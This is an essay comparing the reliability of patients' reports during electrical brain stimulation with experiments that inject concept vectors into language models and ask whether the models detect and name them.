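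With full access to a network, a researcher still has to propose a role for a component and test predictions based on that role, as Belkhir and colleagues did with the timing of the current. She can tell that a state is unnatural, but generally not whether this invalidates her conclusion. Like the surgeon, she can only detect functions that her chosen inputs require.

Redundancy is easier to study in a network than in a brain, but testing every combination of components is impractical. Testing the attention heads in GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 runs per prompt. Testing every pair takes 10,296 runs, and testing every set of three takes 487,344. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, in which the researcher disables the most important component, keeps it disabled and looks for the next. This will find a backup component that has no effect only because another acts first. If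 two components act at the same time and either would be enough, the search may never get started, because neither looks important when disabled alone.

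## How far could patients' reports be trusted?

Penfield could learn what his patients felt only from what they told him. In 1934 he stimulated the right temporal lobe of a 14-year-old girl known as J.V., who cried out that she could hear a large number of people shouting. "They are yelling at me for doing something wrong," she said. When questioned, she added that she could hear her mother and brothers. According to *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022), this was presumably the first of what Penfield later called experiential responses, in which a stimulated patient reports reliving or perceiving a past experience.

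J.V.'s report contains three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence:

| Claim | J.V.'s version | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Something happened | She heard something | Compare real trials with sham trials |
| What it was like | Many people were shouting | Compare the report with what the site does without stimulation |
| What it was, or why it happened | It was her mother and brothers, in what Penfield took to be a memory | Find a record of the event, or establish the cause independently |

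Patients are usually right that something happened. Their descriptions of what it was like are harder to check, though reports of bodily sensations have held up well. There is often no way to confirm what patients say an experience was or why they had it, and some of their explanations have been wrong.

### Did anything happen?

A patient who knows that a doctor is stimulating her brain expects to feel something. She may also have an itch or a passing mood that has nothing to do with the current. Sham trials measure how often patients mistake such feelings for effects of the stimulation.

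*Fidelity of first-person reports following intracranial neuromodulation of the human brain* (Fox and Parvizi, 2020) reports on 159 sham trials in 44 patients with epilepsy at Stanford. These patients had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures, so doctors could test them after surgery instead of during it. In a sham trial, the experimenter adjusted the settings and pressed the same buttons as in real stimulation, but no current flowed. The experimenter then asked the usual open questions, such as "Did you notice anything?"

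Patients reported an effect in 11 of the 159 sham trials, a false positive rate of 6.9%. These reports came from 11 different patients out of 44, and none was elaborate. Many resembled the effect of a recent real trial. Two patients, for example, reported a smell just after real stimulation had produced one. Another false report came from a patient who had just had a mild seizure, and another from a patient who felt an urge to urinate that may have been unrelated to the test.

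Fox and Parvizi suggest that a less strict count could leave out such cases, which would lower the rate further. But a patient who attributes a lingering smell to the latest trial has still made a mistake, and patients could make the same mistake in a real trial, where nobody would notice it.

Fox and Parvizi also emphasise that 75% of the patients never made an error. This adds little to the overall rate, because each patient had only 3.6 sham trials on average. If every patient had the same 6.9% chance of an error on each trial, the share expected to make none would be roughly:

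(1 − 0.069)^3.6 ≈ 0.77

So even if all the patients were equally prone to error, about three quarters of them would have had a perfect record.

Fox and colleagues also included sham trials when they mapped responses across the whole cortex in 67 Stanford patients. Patients reported an effect in 11 of the 116 sham trials (9.5%). Seven patients made these errors, one of them five times. Fox and Parvizi, however, say that no patient in their sample made more than one. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. Both draw on about a decade of tests at the same hospital, so their samples may overlap, and combining their results could count some trials twice.

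Doctors often repeat a stimulation to confirm a response, but if a few patients make most of the errors, repetition is a much weaker safeguard with those patients. If errors were independent and each trial had a 9.5% chance of one, a patient would make two in a row only 0.9% of the time. But a patient who reported an effect on half of all sham trials would make two in a row 25% of the time, and only sham trials with that patient would reveal the high error rate.

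Even a low false positive rate can make a sizable share of reports false where real effects are rare. Suppose doctors stimulate 100 sites once each and patients report an effect at 20 of them. If patients also report an effect 7% of the time when nothing has happened, about six of the 20 reports are probably false.

### Better blinding

Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, took more precautions when they stimulated the insula, a region of cortex hidden beneath the temporal and frontal lobes, in 50 patients. Each patient sat up in bed facing a camera, with no investigator in direct view, because an investigator's expression might give a clue. The investigators changed the settings silently and used a function built into the stimulator to mix sham and real trials at random. Someone who knew neither the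 study's aims nor the settings transcribed the recordings.

Parvizi and colleagues accepted a report only if it met three conditions:

- the patient gave it during real trials but not during sham trials;
- it recurred when they stimulated the same site again;
- the effect grew stronger as they increased the current.

These conditions would exclude most lingering smells and chance urges. They might also exclude some real effects, such as a sensation that does not vary in strength. The precautions kept patients from knowing which trials were real, but a neurologist was watching the stimulation computer, and a change in the neurologist's tone of voice could have given patients a hint.

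The same group applied similar rules to the cingulate cortex and precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain, in *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, 2026). They describe reports during sham trials as very rare, "3 of 1837 trials". It is unclear whether the 1,837 trials were all shams or included real stimulation, so the figure can't yet be used as an error rate. If they were all shams, the false positive rate was 0.16%, about a fortieth of Fox and Parvizi's figure. It would then be strange for Lyu and colleagues to call their result consistent with that earlier one, as they do.

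Sham trials also cannot show how often patients miss a real effect. Patients reported nothing at 81 of 93 sites (87%) in the front end of the insula, even though the silent sites in the insula received at least as much current as the responsive ones. But when Parvizi and colleagues applied single pulses to the front end, they recorded strong responses in the rest of the insula. The front end also became more active when patients spotted a rare picture in a series. A patient can therefore correctly report feeling nothing while the stimulated tissue influences other parts of her brain.

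### What did it feel like?

Researchers can check a report of a bodily sensation against anatomy, because each side of the brain mostly receives sensation from the opposite side of the body. In the rear part of the insula, Parvizi and colleagues found that when patients reported a sensation on one side, such as in the left hand, the stimulated site was in the opposite half of the brain 99.2% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time. A patient who knew where her electrodes were, but not that the connections cross over, might guess wrong more than half the time.

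Other evidence also supported patients' reports of where in the body they felt a sensation. The sites that produced feelings in the leg lay furthest back, followed by those for the arm and then the mouth. Parvizi and colleagues checked this order against recordings from 37 other patients in Milan, where researchers had stimulated nerves in the leg, arm and face and recorded which parts of the insula responded first. The recordings showed the same order, and they did not depend on anyone's description of a sensation.

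Visual reports have passed a similar test. Most of the patients who drew their phosphenes for Winawer and Parvizi placed them where the researchers had predicted from recordings of the same tissue. In all these cases, the patient gives the answer that the researcher has independent reason to expect.

There is no comparable standard for a feeling of dread. Five of Parvizi and colleagues' patients reported anxiety or nervousness, and others described "waves of energy" in the chest, abdomen or throat. Lyu and colleagues cite a sense of foreboding that came with changes in heart rate and a feeling of being able to face a challenge. A heart monitor could confirm that the patient's body had reacted, but her heart might also race from excitement or effort, so researchers would have to rely on her description of the feeling.

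Some patients notice a change but cannot describe it. Lyu and colleagues classed the responses at about 10 of their 660 sites as indeterminate, either for this reason or because the recording or notes were poor. They also note that a report depends on the patient's attention, vocabulary and willingness to talk. A patient with few words for a sensation may still detect it as reliably as anyone else.

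A patient's description can also become more detailed when the stimulation is repeated. NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes* describe a patient of Penfield's who first heard something she could not identify. When he stimulated the same place again, she thought it was a mother calling her child. We can't tell from her words alone whether the second stimulation produced a clearer experience or she tried harder to make sense of a vague one.

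### Penfield's record of experience

One of Penfield's patients found herself in her kitchen, listening to her son playing outside and to the passing cars that might endanger him. Another saw a travelling circus at night. The online textbook chapter *brain stimulation* describes a musician who heard a song from *Guys and Dolls*. Penfield believed that reports like these came from memory. The experiences stopped as soon as he turned off the current and returned when he turned it on again, according to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of how psychoanalysts took up brain stimulation.

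This timing is good evidence that the current caused the experiences, but it does not show that they were memories. Penfield, however, compared the effect to starting a wire recorder or a film with a soundtrack inside the brain, and claimed to have found "a permanent record of the stream of consciousness". If he was right, the brain stores everything a person attends to, and forgetting is only a failure to retrieve it.

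Penfield's evidence came from a small minority of his patients. In 1963, he and his colleague Phanor Perot published a final summary, *The Brain's Record of Auditory and Visual Experience*. Of the 1,132 patients in the series, 40 (3.5%) had experiential responses to stimulation. All of these responses came from stimulating the temporal lobe, which Penfield had done in only 520 patients, so the rate among those patients was 7.7%.

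The second percentage is the fairer measure of how often the procedure worked, since stimulating the hand area could hardly test Penfield's idea. Neither percentage refutes that idea, because a recording might exist in everyone but be difficult to start with an electrode. However, reports of a few scenes each from a few dozen people could not show that the brain keeps a complete record of a life.

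### Neisser's objection

The psychologist Ulric Neisser made this point in his 1967 textbook *Cognitive Psychology*. In a passage that Sjöberg quotes, he reconstructs Penfield's reasoning as three inferences and rejects all of them:

1. The scenes feel familiar, so they must be memories and not fantasies. Neisser replies that things often feel familiar in daily life when they are not.
2. The scenes are vivid, so they must be accurate. Some people see equally vivid images as they fall asleep, without recalling anything that happened.
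3. The scenes include trivial events, so the record must be complete. Remembering some trivial events does not show that a person has forgotten none.

Neisser accepted that the current had an effect, and thought it might act on the processes that build perceptions. He compared the patients' experiences to dreams, which he called "synthetic constructions". Dreams often include real people and places, so a patient could hear her mother's voice in a scene that never happened.

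The reply to the third inference damages Penfield's argument most, because it would hold even if every scene were an accurate memory. The first two replies show only that the scenes could be false. To show that they were false, critics would need evidence about how the scenes arose.

In *Psychological Responses in the Human to Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation* (1964), George Mahl and colleagues described stimulating a patient's temporal lobe while interviewing her. They proposed that what she reported depended partly on what had been on her mind just beforehand. On this view, the current changes how the patient's mind is working, and her recent thoughts supply much of the content. This would explain why an operation might bring up family voices or fears. Researchers could test the idea by changing the topic of conversation and stimulating the same site again, which should change what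 the patient reports.

### How stimulation could create a false memory

Sjöberg develops Neisser's idea with a theory from memory research called source attribution. According to this theory, memories are not labelled with their source, so when something comes to mind, a person has to judge whether it is a memory, usually without noticing that she is doing so. Sjöberg gives the example of a patient who has to remember the words "rabbit", "watch" and "truck". He later recalls the first two, then the word "bicycle" comes to mind, and after some hesitation he decides that the examiner must have said it.

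A false memory during stimulation could arise in the same way. The current might produce a sound or an image that the patient mistakes for part of her past. It might also impair her judgement about where the sound or image came from. The surgeon could influence that judgement too, by asking what the experience reminds her of or by showing particular interest in memories.

J.V.'s report fits this account. The site Penfield stimulated lies next to the primary auditory cortex, so the current may have produced a confused noise that she heard as people shouting. She identified her family only when questioned. No record shows how she and Penfield came to regard the scene as a memory.

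A review of other published cases, cited by Sjöberg, also found that most reports were sketchy and their content depended on the site stimulated. All the memories of music or voices came from stimulating the upper temporal lobe or the neighbouring part of the insula, which both border the auditory cortex. If the current were replaying a recording of a whole event, the memory should include both sights and sounds, whichever site was stimulated.

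The most direct evidence comes from memory tests in which the experimenter knows the right answer. In a 1982 study that Sjöberg describes, Itzhak Fried and colleagues showed patients a face or a slanted line, distracted them, and then asked them to pick it out from several choices. When the researchers stimulated the upper temporal lobe during the choice, patients were more likely to say they remembered a face or line they had not seen. Stimulating the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe needed to form memories, has had similar effects.

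The tests show that stimulating certain places in the brain can make people misjudge what they remember. Sjöberg argues that experiential responses come from the same places and are therefore probably mistakes of the same kind. But these places also take part in normal memory, so both real and false memories would be likely to arise there. Wrongly recognising a line is also very different from suddenly hearing one's family shout.

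### Why modern surgeons rarely see these responses

Surgeons still stimulate the cortex of awake patients, especially when removing tumours, but Sjöberg says nobody has reported an experiential response in such an operation for half a century. *Awake Craniotomy and Memory Induction Through Electrical Stimulation* (Curot, Roux and colleagues, 2020) discusses nine possible explanations. One is that surgeons interested in memories ask about them more, which encourages patients to mention them.

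Sjöberg takes this as support for the false-memory account, because an interested surgeon may also encourage patients to treat a vague image as a memory. But the same interest could lead patients to report true memories they would otherwise not mention. Penfield's patients also had epilepsy, often with seizures that began in the temporal lobe, while many patients in modern awake surgery have tumours elsewhere. The missing reports suggest that something about Penfield's patients or his method mattered, but they don't show what it was.

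Experiential responses were more common in a trial of deep brain stimulation for Alzheimer's disease, in which doctors implanted electrodes near the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus. Of 42 patients, 20 reported memory flashbacks. One patient at first had only a general idea of helping someone find something on his property. When the doctors raised the stimulation from 7 to 10 volts, he added that it had happened at night, around Halloween.

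In this report, the effect grew with the strength of the stimulation, which met one of the conditions that Parvizi and colleagues set for their insula study. This helps to show that the stimulation caused the experience, but not whether the event took place, because a stronger stimulus could make either a real memory or an imagined scene more detailed.

The Alzheimer's trial found no stable improvement in patients' scores on memory tests. Sjöberg counts this against the idea that stimulation enhances memory, and he is right that it undermines hopes for a treatment. It is weaker evidence on whether the flashbacks were real memories, because a stimulus could bring back one real memory without helping the patient learn a list of words.

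Sjöberg thinks it is virtually impossible, with present knowledge, to prove or disprove any detailed theory of experiential responses. He notes that nobody can reliably tell a true memory from a false one by its wording, and that none of the published cases includes detailed records of the original event.

### A patient who remembered high school

The best evidence that stimulation can retrieve real memories comes from a single patient. Jacobs, Lega and Anderson (2012), in *Explaining How Brain Stimulation Can Evoke Memories*, describe a man in his thirties with electrodes on the surface of his brain. When they stimulated one site on the underside of his left temporal lobe, he began to remember high school. "Why is this suddenly popping in my head?" he asked. It happened again a few minutes later, and twice more in a second session 14 days later. No other site had this effect. His seizures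 began with a vague feeling of déjà vu, never with memories of school.

Jacobs and colleagues then recorded activity at the same electrodes with the current off while the man answered 32 questions, half of them about his high school, ten times each. About 0.4 seconds after a question appeared, high-frequency activity at the electrode that had evoked the memories was lower for questions about high school than for the others. No other electrode showed a clear difference.

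This kind of activity rises and falls with how often nearby nerve cells fire. Jacobs and colleagues think the current suppressed the cells at the site, which partly reproduced the state they are in when the man remembers high school. The rest of his brain could then have filled in the memory. The resemblance was only partial because activity at the site rose above its resting level for every kind of question, though it rose less for questions about high school.

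The questions about high school might also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to their topic. For example, the man found the answers slightly harder to picture. Jacobs and colleagues controlled for this and for how quickly he responded, and the topic still predicted the activity. They also found lower activity for questions about his own life in general, so the site's activity was not specific to high school.

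The experiment supports a patient's report of a memory, much as the nerve recordings supported reports of sensations in the insula. The man said the current made him think of high school, and the same site responded differently to high school when no current was flowing. This is hard to explain if the content came only from whatever was on his mind. After the first session he might have expected to think of school again, but that would not explain why only that site produced the memories, unless he could tell which site the researchers were stimulating.

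The result supports the man's report that his memories were about high school, but not the accuracy of any event he remembered. Jacobs and colleagues report no attempt to check the memories with classmates or school records. The current could have brought high school to mind, and he could then have constructed a scene from what he knew about it. Both Jacobs and colleagues' account of how the experience started and Neisser's account of how the scene formed would then be right.

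A better test would look for details that the patient could not recall before the stimulation and that someone else could confirm afterwards. Researchers would also need to ask for details after sham trials, because people often remember more when they try again. Even many correct details would show only that some memories had been hard to reach, not that the brain keeps a permanent record of everything.

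### Who caused the movement?

Movements are easier to verify, because an observer can see whether they happened and the surgeon knows when the current was on. Penfield often asked patients about the movements he produced. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he recalled that they always answered with some version of "I didn't do that. You did." The textbook chapter *brain stimulation* quotes another of his patients, who said that her leg had moved by itself.

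These patients were right about the cause, but they knew that a surgeon was stimulating their brains, so they could have inferred it. Their answers may have reflected both this obvious inference and the lack of any feeling that they had decided to move. The patient whose leg "moved itself" described the lack of intention but didn't name the cause.

Stimulating the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, can produce something closer to an intention. In *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation* (1991), Fried and colleagues found that a weak current there gave some patients an urge to move a particular part of the body, or a sense that it was about to move. A stronger current at the same site could produce an actual movement.

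Only the patient can feel an urge, but a movement can partly confirm her report. If she feels an urge to raise her right arm, and a stronger current at the same site then raises it, her report gave the doctors information about the site that they could check by watching her arm. The movement does not show what the urge felt like, or whether she would have described it as her own.

In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Michel Desmurget and colleagues studied seven patients during awake surgery. When they stimulated the lower part of the parietal lobe, patients felt a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, but recordings from their muscles showed no electrical activity.

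When they stimulated the premotor cortex, in front of the primary motor cortex, the patients' limbs or mouths moved, but the patients denied having moved. Penfield had seen a milder version of the opposite error in 1937, when a patient felt his thumb move although it stayed still.

Both groups of patients were wrong about a simple physical fact, but their reports were still useful. The patients who believed they had moved did so when the current reached a certain strength at a particular place. Their statements were therefore evidence about how the brain produces the sense of having moved, though they were useless as evidence about the position of an arm.

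Whether a report is correct depends on what it is supposed to measure. "I moved" may be correct in all but its wording if it is meant to show that stimulation changed the patient's experience, but the muscle recordings show that she did not move. A researcher who had only her words could not tell that the report was wrong about the movement.

### Reasons for laughing

In *Electric Current Stimulates Laughter* (1998), Fried and colleagues described a 16-year-old girl known as A.K. When they stimulated a small area near the front of her left supplementary motor area, she smiled or laughed, and she felt amused. A weak current produced only a smile, while stronger currents produced hearty laughter that lasted longer as the current increased.

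When they asked why she was laughing, A.K. gave a different reason each time, depending on what she was doing. When she was naming a picture of a horse, she said the horse was funny. Another time, she said the people standing around her were funny.

Her reports of what happened and how it felt were probably accurate. The laughter was audible and grew with the current, and there is little reason to doubt that she felt amused. But she attributed her laughter to whatever was in front of her, although the current was the only thing all the episodes had in common. If she meant that the horse alone had made her laugh, this was confabulation, a sincere-sounding account that is not based on the state it is supposed to describe.

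A more generous reading is that the current made everything seem funny, including the horse. A.K. would then have described her experience correctly but left out the cause, which she had no way to feel. She had an ordinary explanation for her laughter, since people often laugh at things they see. Penfield's patients, who disowned their movements, had no such explanation, and a hand that moves without any intention seems strange enough to make the person look for an outside cause.

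Her doctors did not have to rely on either explanation, because they controlled the current. They could also have shown her the picture of the horse in a sham trial, without current. If she hadn't laughed, the picture alone could not explain her earlier laughter, however funny it had seemed to her during stimulation.

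## Can a language model notice and name what has been injected into it?

When J.V. told Penfield that her mother and brothers were shouting, he knew he had turned on the current but not what it should have made her hear. In concept injection, the experimenter also knows what the language model should name, because the vector she adds to its activations represents a known word. She asks the model whether it detects anything and checks whether it names that word.

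The method comes from Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which first appeared in October 2025. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and he tested nine of them. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) calls the technique "a kind of targeted digital neurosurgery".

Concept injection is the closest existing counterpart to stimulating a patient's brain and asking what she feels. The site is a layer of the network, the perturbation is the added vector, and the readout is the model's written answer. The control trials, in which the experimenter asks the same question but adds no vector, correspond to sham trials.

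### How the experiment works

Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly selected words, including "dust", "trumpets", "secrecy" and "bread". For each word, he gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and recorded the activation at the last position before the answer, where the model is about to discuss dust. He then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words:

v(dust) = activation for "dust" − average activation for 100 other words

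He added this vector to the residual stream with a strength α of 1, 2, 4 or 8. He tried layers spread evenly through the network, always injecting the vector at the layer it came from.

Lindsey told the model that an interpretability researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued until the end of the answer. There were 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and injection strength.

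Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right word or a closely related one. The report had to come before the word or in the same phrase, so an answer that opened with "dust" failed.

One failed answer shows why it matters whether the model reports an injection before or after writing the injected word. After an injection of "amphitheaters" in a late layer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. By then the odd word was in the text, so the model, like any reader, could have inferred from the answer that someone had interfered.

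### Four criteria for introspection

The rule about order belongs to a wider definition. Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness when its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

1. **Accuracy.** The description is correct.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer may only be repeating what it learned in training.
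3. **Internality.** The state influences the description inside the network and not through text the model has already written. A model steered towards bread might write three sentences about bread and then conclude that it is obsessed with bread. That would fail, much as a patient would if she learned that her arm had moved only by looking at it.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The network represents the fact that it is in this state before or while it describes it.

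The fourth criterion is the hardest to grasp and to test. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards the word "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as it would without steering, and the steering then makes "love" the most likely next word. The answer is accurate and grounded, and it did not depend on reading earlier text. But the network may never have represented that it had a thought about love.

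Lindsey avoids this problem by asking a yes-or-no question. A vector for "bread" should make the model more likely to write "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model write "yes". If the model says "yes" with the vector and "no" without it, the network must have computed something about its own unusual state. The vectors did not make "yes" more likely when he asked unrelated questions, which counts against a general bias toward "yes". He regards the result as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the metacognitive representation itself.

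The design tests detection more strictly than naming. The vector stays active while the model answers, so once the model has said it detects a thought about something, the steering could supply the word, as in the "love" example. Lindsey accepts this and considers the initial detection the more interesting result.

### What Claude Opus 4.1 reported

Claude Opus 4.1 and its predecessor, Opus 4, did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and had a strength of 2. A strength of 4 worked about as well. In 100 control trials with no injection, Opus 4.1 never reported one.

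Both figures are uncertain. Ten successes in 50 trials (20%) is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. Lindsey also chose the best layer and strength from many combinations, which tends to inflate the rate. The inflation is probably small, because a slightly different prompt gave 18% in another 50 trials. A model with a true false positive rate of 3% would make no errors in 100 control trials about 5% of the time. Even 3% would be less than half the rate Fox and Parvizi found in patients.

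Success also depended on the type of word. Lindsey tested names of famous people, names of countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 had some success with all five types, but the most with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

He also injected random vectors, the closest equivalent of Penfield's current. The model reported none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it reported only 9 out of 100. A concept vector can be detected at a quarter of that length, so detection must depend on more than the size of the disturbance.

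When the model did report a random vector, it still named a word, such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania". The words followed no clear pattern, and Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. The model may still have detected the vectors. Similarly, the patient A.K. laughed because doctors stimulated her brain, but she attributed her laughter to whatever was in front of her.

Successful answers also contained details that nobody can check. When injected with "constellations", Opus 4.1 named the concept but added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly" in its processing. Lindsey treats only the detection and the name as verified and says the rest may be embellishment.

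### A more open question

The main prompt states that the injected thought is about a specific word, so the model only has to say yes and produce a word. Doctors usually ask patients a more open question, such as whether they noticed anything.

Lindsey also asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one. The injection clearly had an effect, but nearly half of the yes answers under injection would probably have occurred without it. Only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested any awareness of the concept. In one, after an injection of "memories", the model described "different textures of remembering".

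The model's false positive rate of 20% is also much higher than the patients' 6.9%, but the comparison is not quite fair because the patients knew that doctors were testing electrodes in their brains, while the model had no reason to expect an experiment. To match the hospital procedure more closely, researchers could tell the model that an intervention is possible without saying what kind of thing it might notice.

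### Too weak and too strong

Opus 4.1 usually reported nothing when the injection was weak. Some of these injections may have been below a threshold, like a current too weak to move a finger. But the model missed some concepts even at strengths that were enough for it to detect others.

In other trials, the model reported no injection even though its answer showed the effects of one. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". A model's failure to report an injection is therefore poor evidence that the injection had no effect. Similarly, stimulating the front end of the insula changed activity elsewhere in the brain, although most patients felt nothing.

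At high injection strengths, the concept dominated the model's output, an effect Lindsey calls "brain damage". With "dust", the model described a speck of dust as if it could see one. With "vegetables", it stopped answering the question and wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Stronger injections often produced garbled text.

The other models' results varied in ways that general ability does not explain. Lindsey tested some base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to act as assistants. They often reported injections that had not happened, and none reported real ones often enough to offset these false positives. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusing requests also had high false positive rates. The further training therefore seems to matter a great deal, though it is unclear whether it creates the ability to detect an injection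 or only makes the model more cautious about reporting one.

### Detection without identification

Lindsey's success rate counts only trials in which the model both detects and identifies the injected concept, so it cannot show whether a model sometimes does one without the other. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured detection and identification separately. They repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest models that anyone can download, and added 771 nouns to Lindsey's 50 words.

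| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with an injection | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Detection at the worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Identification at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

These rates are not directly comparable with Claude's 20% because Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent answers, whereas Lindsey counted them as failures. The control samples are also small. A model with a 5% false positive rate would have about a one in five chance of producing no false positives in 30 trials. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself, so some of its detections may only reflect the wording of the prompt.

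The gap between detection and identification is still large, and in Qwen the two peaked at different layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning the network detects that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, a model names the right word only because the steering makes that word a more likely output.

### Why "apple"?

The wrong guesses are their most striking evidence. Qwen named a specific wrong word 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses were "apple", with "dog" second at 6%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lindsey's results for Claude show a somewhat similar pattern. In the false positives from a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, the most common words were "apple" and "elephant".

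"Apple" seems to be Qwen's default word. Qwen gives it a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". A plausible explanation is that once the model has answered yes, it has to name something and falls back on the default. This explanation fits Llama less well, because Llama gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% when asked to name a word.

The other guesses were also typical nouns. With "apple" left out, Qwen's wrong guesses had an average concreteness of 4.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.70 for the words injected in those trials, and were more positive in tone. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the network had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should be related to the injected word, just as someone who half-recognised "wedding" might say "marriage".

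The grading weakens this argument somewhat. Lederman and Mahowald told the model that graded the answers to be extremely lenient, so it may have accepted "marriage" for "wedding", which would have kept such near misses off the list of wrong guesses. Still, lenient grading cannot explain why a single word made up three quarters of that list, or why identification was so rare even though near misses may have counted as correct.

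### Priming and timing

In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald tested whether they could change identification more than detection. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". They replaced this with the word they were going to inject, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. Without an injection, neither model ever reported one, so the odd word alone did not cause false positives.

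With an injection, the hint helped identification more than detection. These are the layers where each measure rose the most:

| | Without the hint | With the hint | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, detection | 22.7% | 34.1% | 11.4 |
| Qwen, identification | 6.1% | 23.8% | 17.7 |
| Llama, detection | 28.7% | 36.5% | 7.8 |
| Llama, identification | 8.1% | 17.4% | 9.3 |

At one late layer, the hint even lowered Qwen's detection rate, from 3.6% to 1.6%. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the two abilities depend on different mechanisms.

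The result shows that a model can detect an injection and then identify the injected word by other means, such as reading it in the conversation. The detection signal may still contain some information about the word. Similarly, a patient who heard a faint, familiar tune would name it more often if someone had just mentioned the title, even though she had heard part of the tune.

The timing of the answers is better evidence. In settings where Qwen did not make the same claim about other models, Lederman and Mahowald counted how many words it wrote before naming a concept. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at the earliest layer tested and about 43 words for injections at the latest.

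They also had a model judge 2,915 of the answers word by word. In many answers, it was clear from the first word that the model had decided there was an injection. Wrong names for the concept came next, and correct names, which were rare, came last. If the network identified the concept when it detected the injection, correct names should appear at least as early as wrong ones. The delay makes more sense if the steering gradually overcomes the default word as the model writes. Consistent with this, correct names became much rarer when the steering stopped before the answer began, while detection hardly changed.

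Another possible reason for the delay is that the model describes a vague impression before it settles on a name. Opus 4.1 did something like this when it mentioned concealment, hiddenness and privacy after an injection of "secrecy". Word counts alone cannot show whether the model is gradually describing an impression or the steering is gradually pushing it towards the name, though the effect of stopping the steering early favours the second explanation.

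Lederman and Mahowald compare their account to an influential theory of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In that theory, people may notice that something unusual has happened in their minds, then make up an explanation of what it was. Sjöberg explains Penfield's experiential responses in much the same way.

### Removing the injection before asking

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found evidence that the content of an injection remains available. They used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music.

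As a transformer reads, it stores vectors for each token that later tokens can draw on through attention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept while the model processed the opening message and a fixed reply, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. The injection was no longer active during the question, but the stored vectors still carried its effects. The model had written nothing during the injection, so it could not infer the concept from its own words.

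They started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". With a prompt similar to Lindsey's, the injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explained how a transformer could have access to its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

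To compare prompts, they used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of trial. For the prompt with the document, this is:

(39.9% + 99.2%) ÷ 2 ≈ 69.6%

The best result across 24 prompts was 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. That prompt combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient with meaningless filler text. The question is easier to answer without introspection, since the injection may simply make the concept salient. A prompt with the false claim that researchers had altered the model's weights did about as well as one that described the intervention correctly, so the model evidently could not tell what kind of intervention it had undergone.

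The document's effect also depended on the model. It raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy to 88.6% but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%. A researcher who tried only one prompt could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the two models.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also looked for the answer inside the network, using the logit lens. A network's final step turns a vector into scores for words. The logit lens applies this step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would write if its computation ended there.

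In the 32-billion-parameter model, which has 64 layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in their larger models. Even on trials where the model denied that anything had been injected, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times what it was without an injection.

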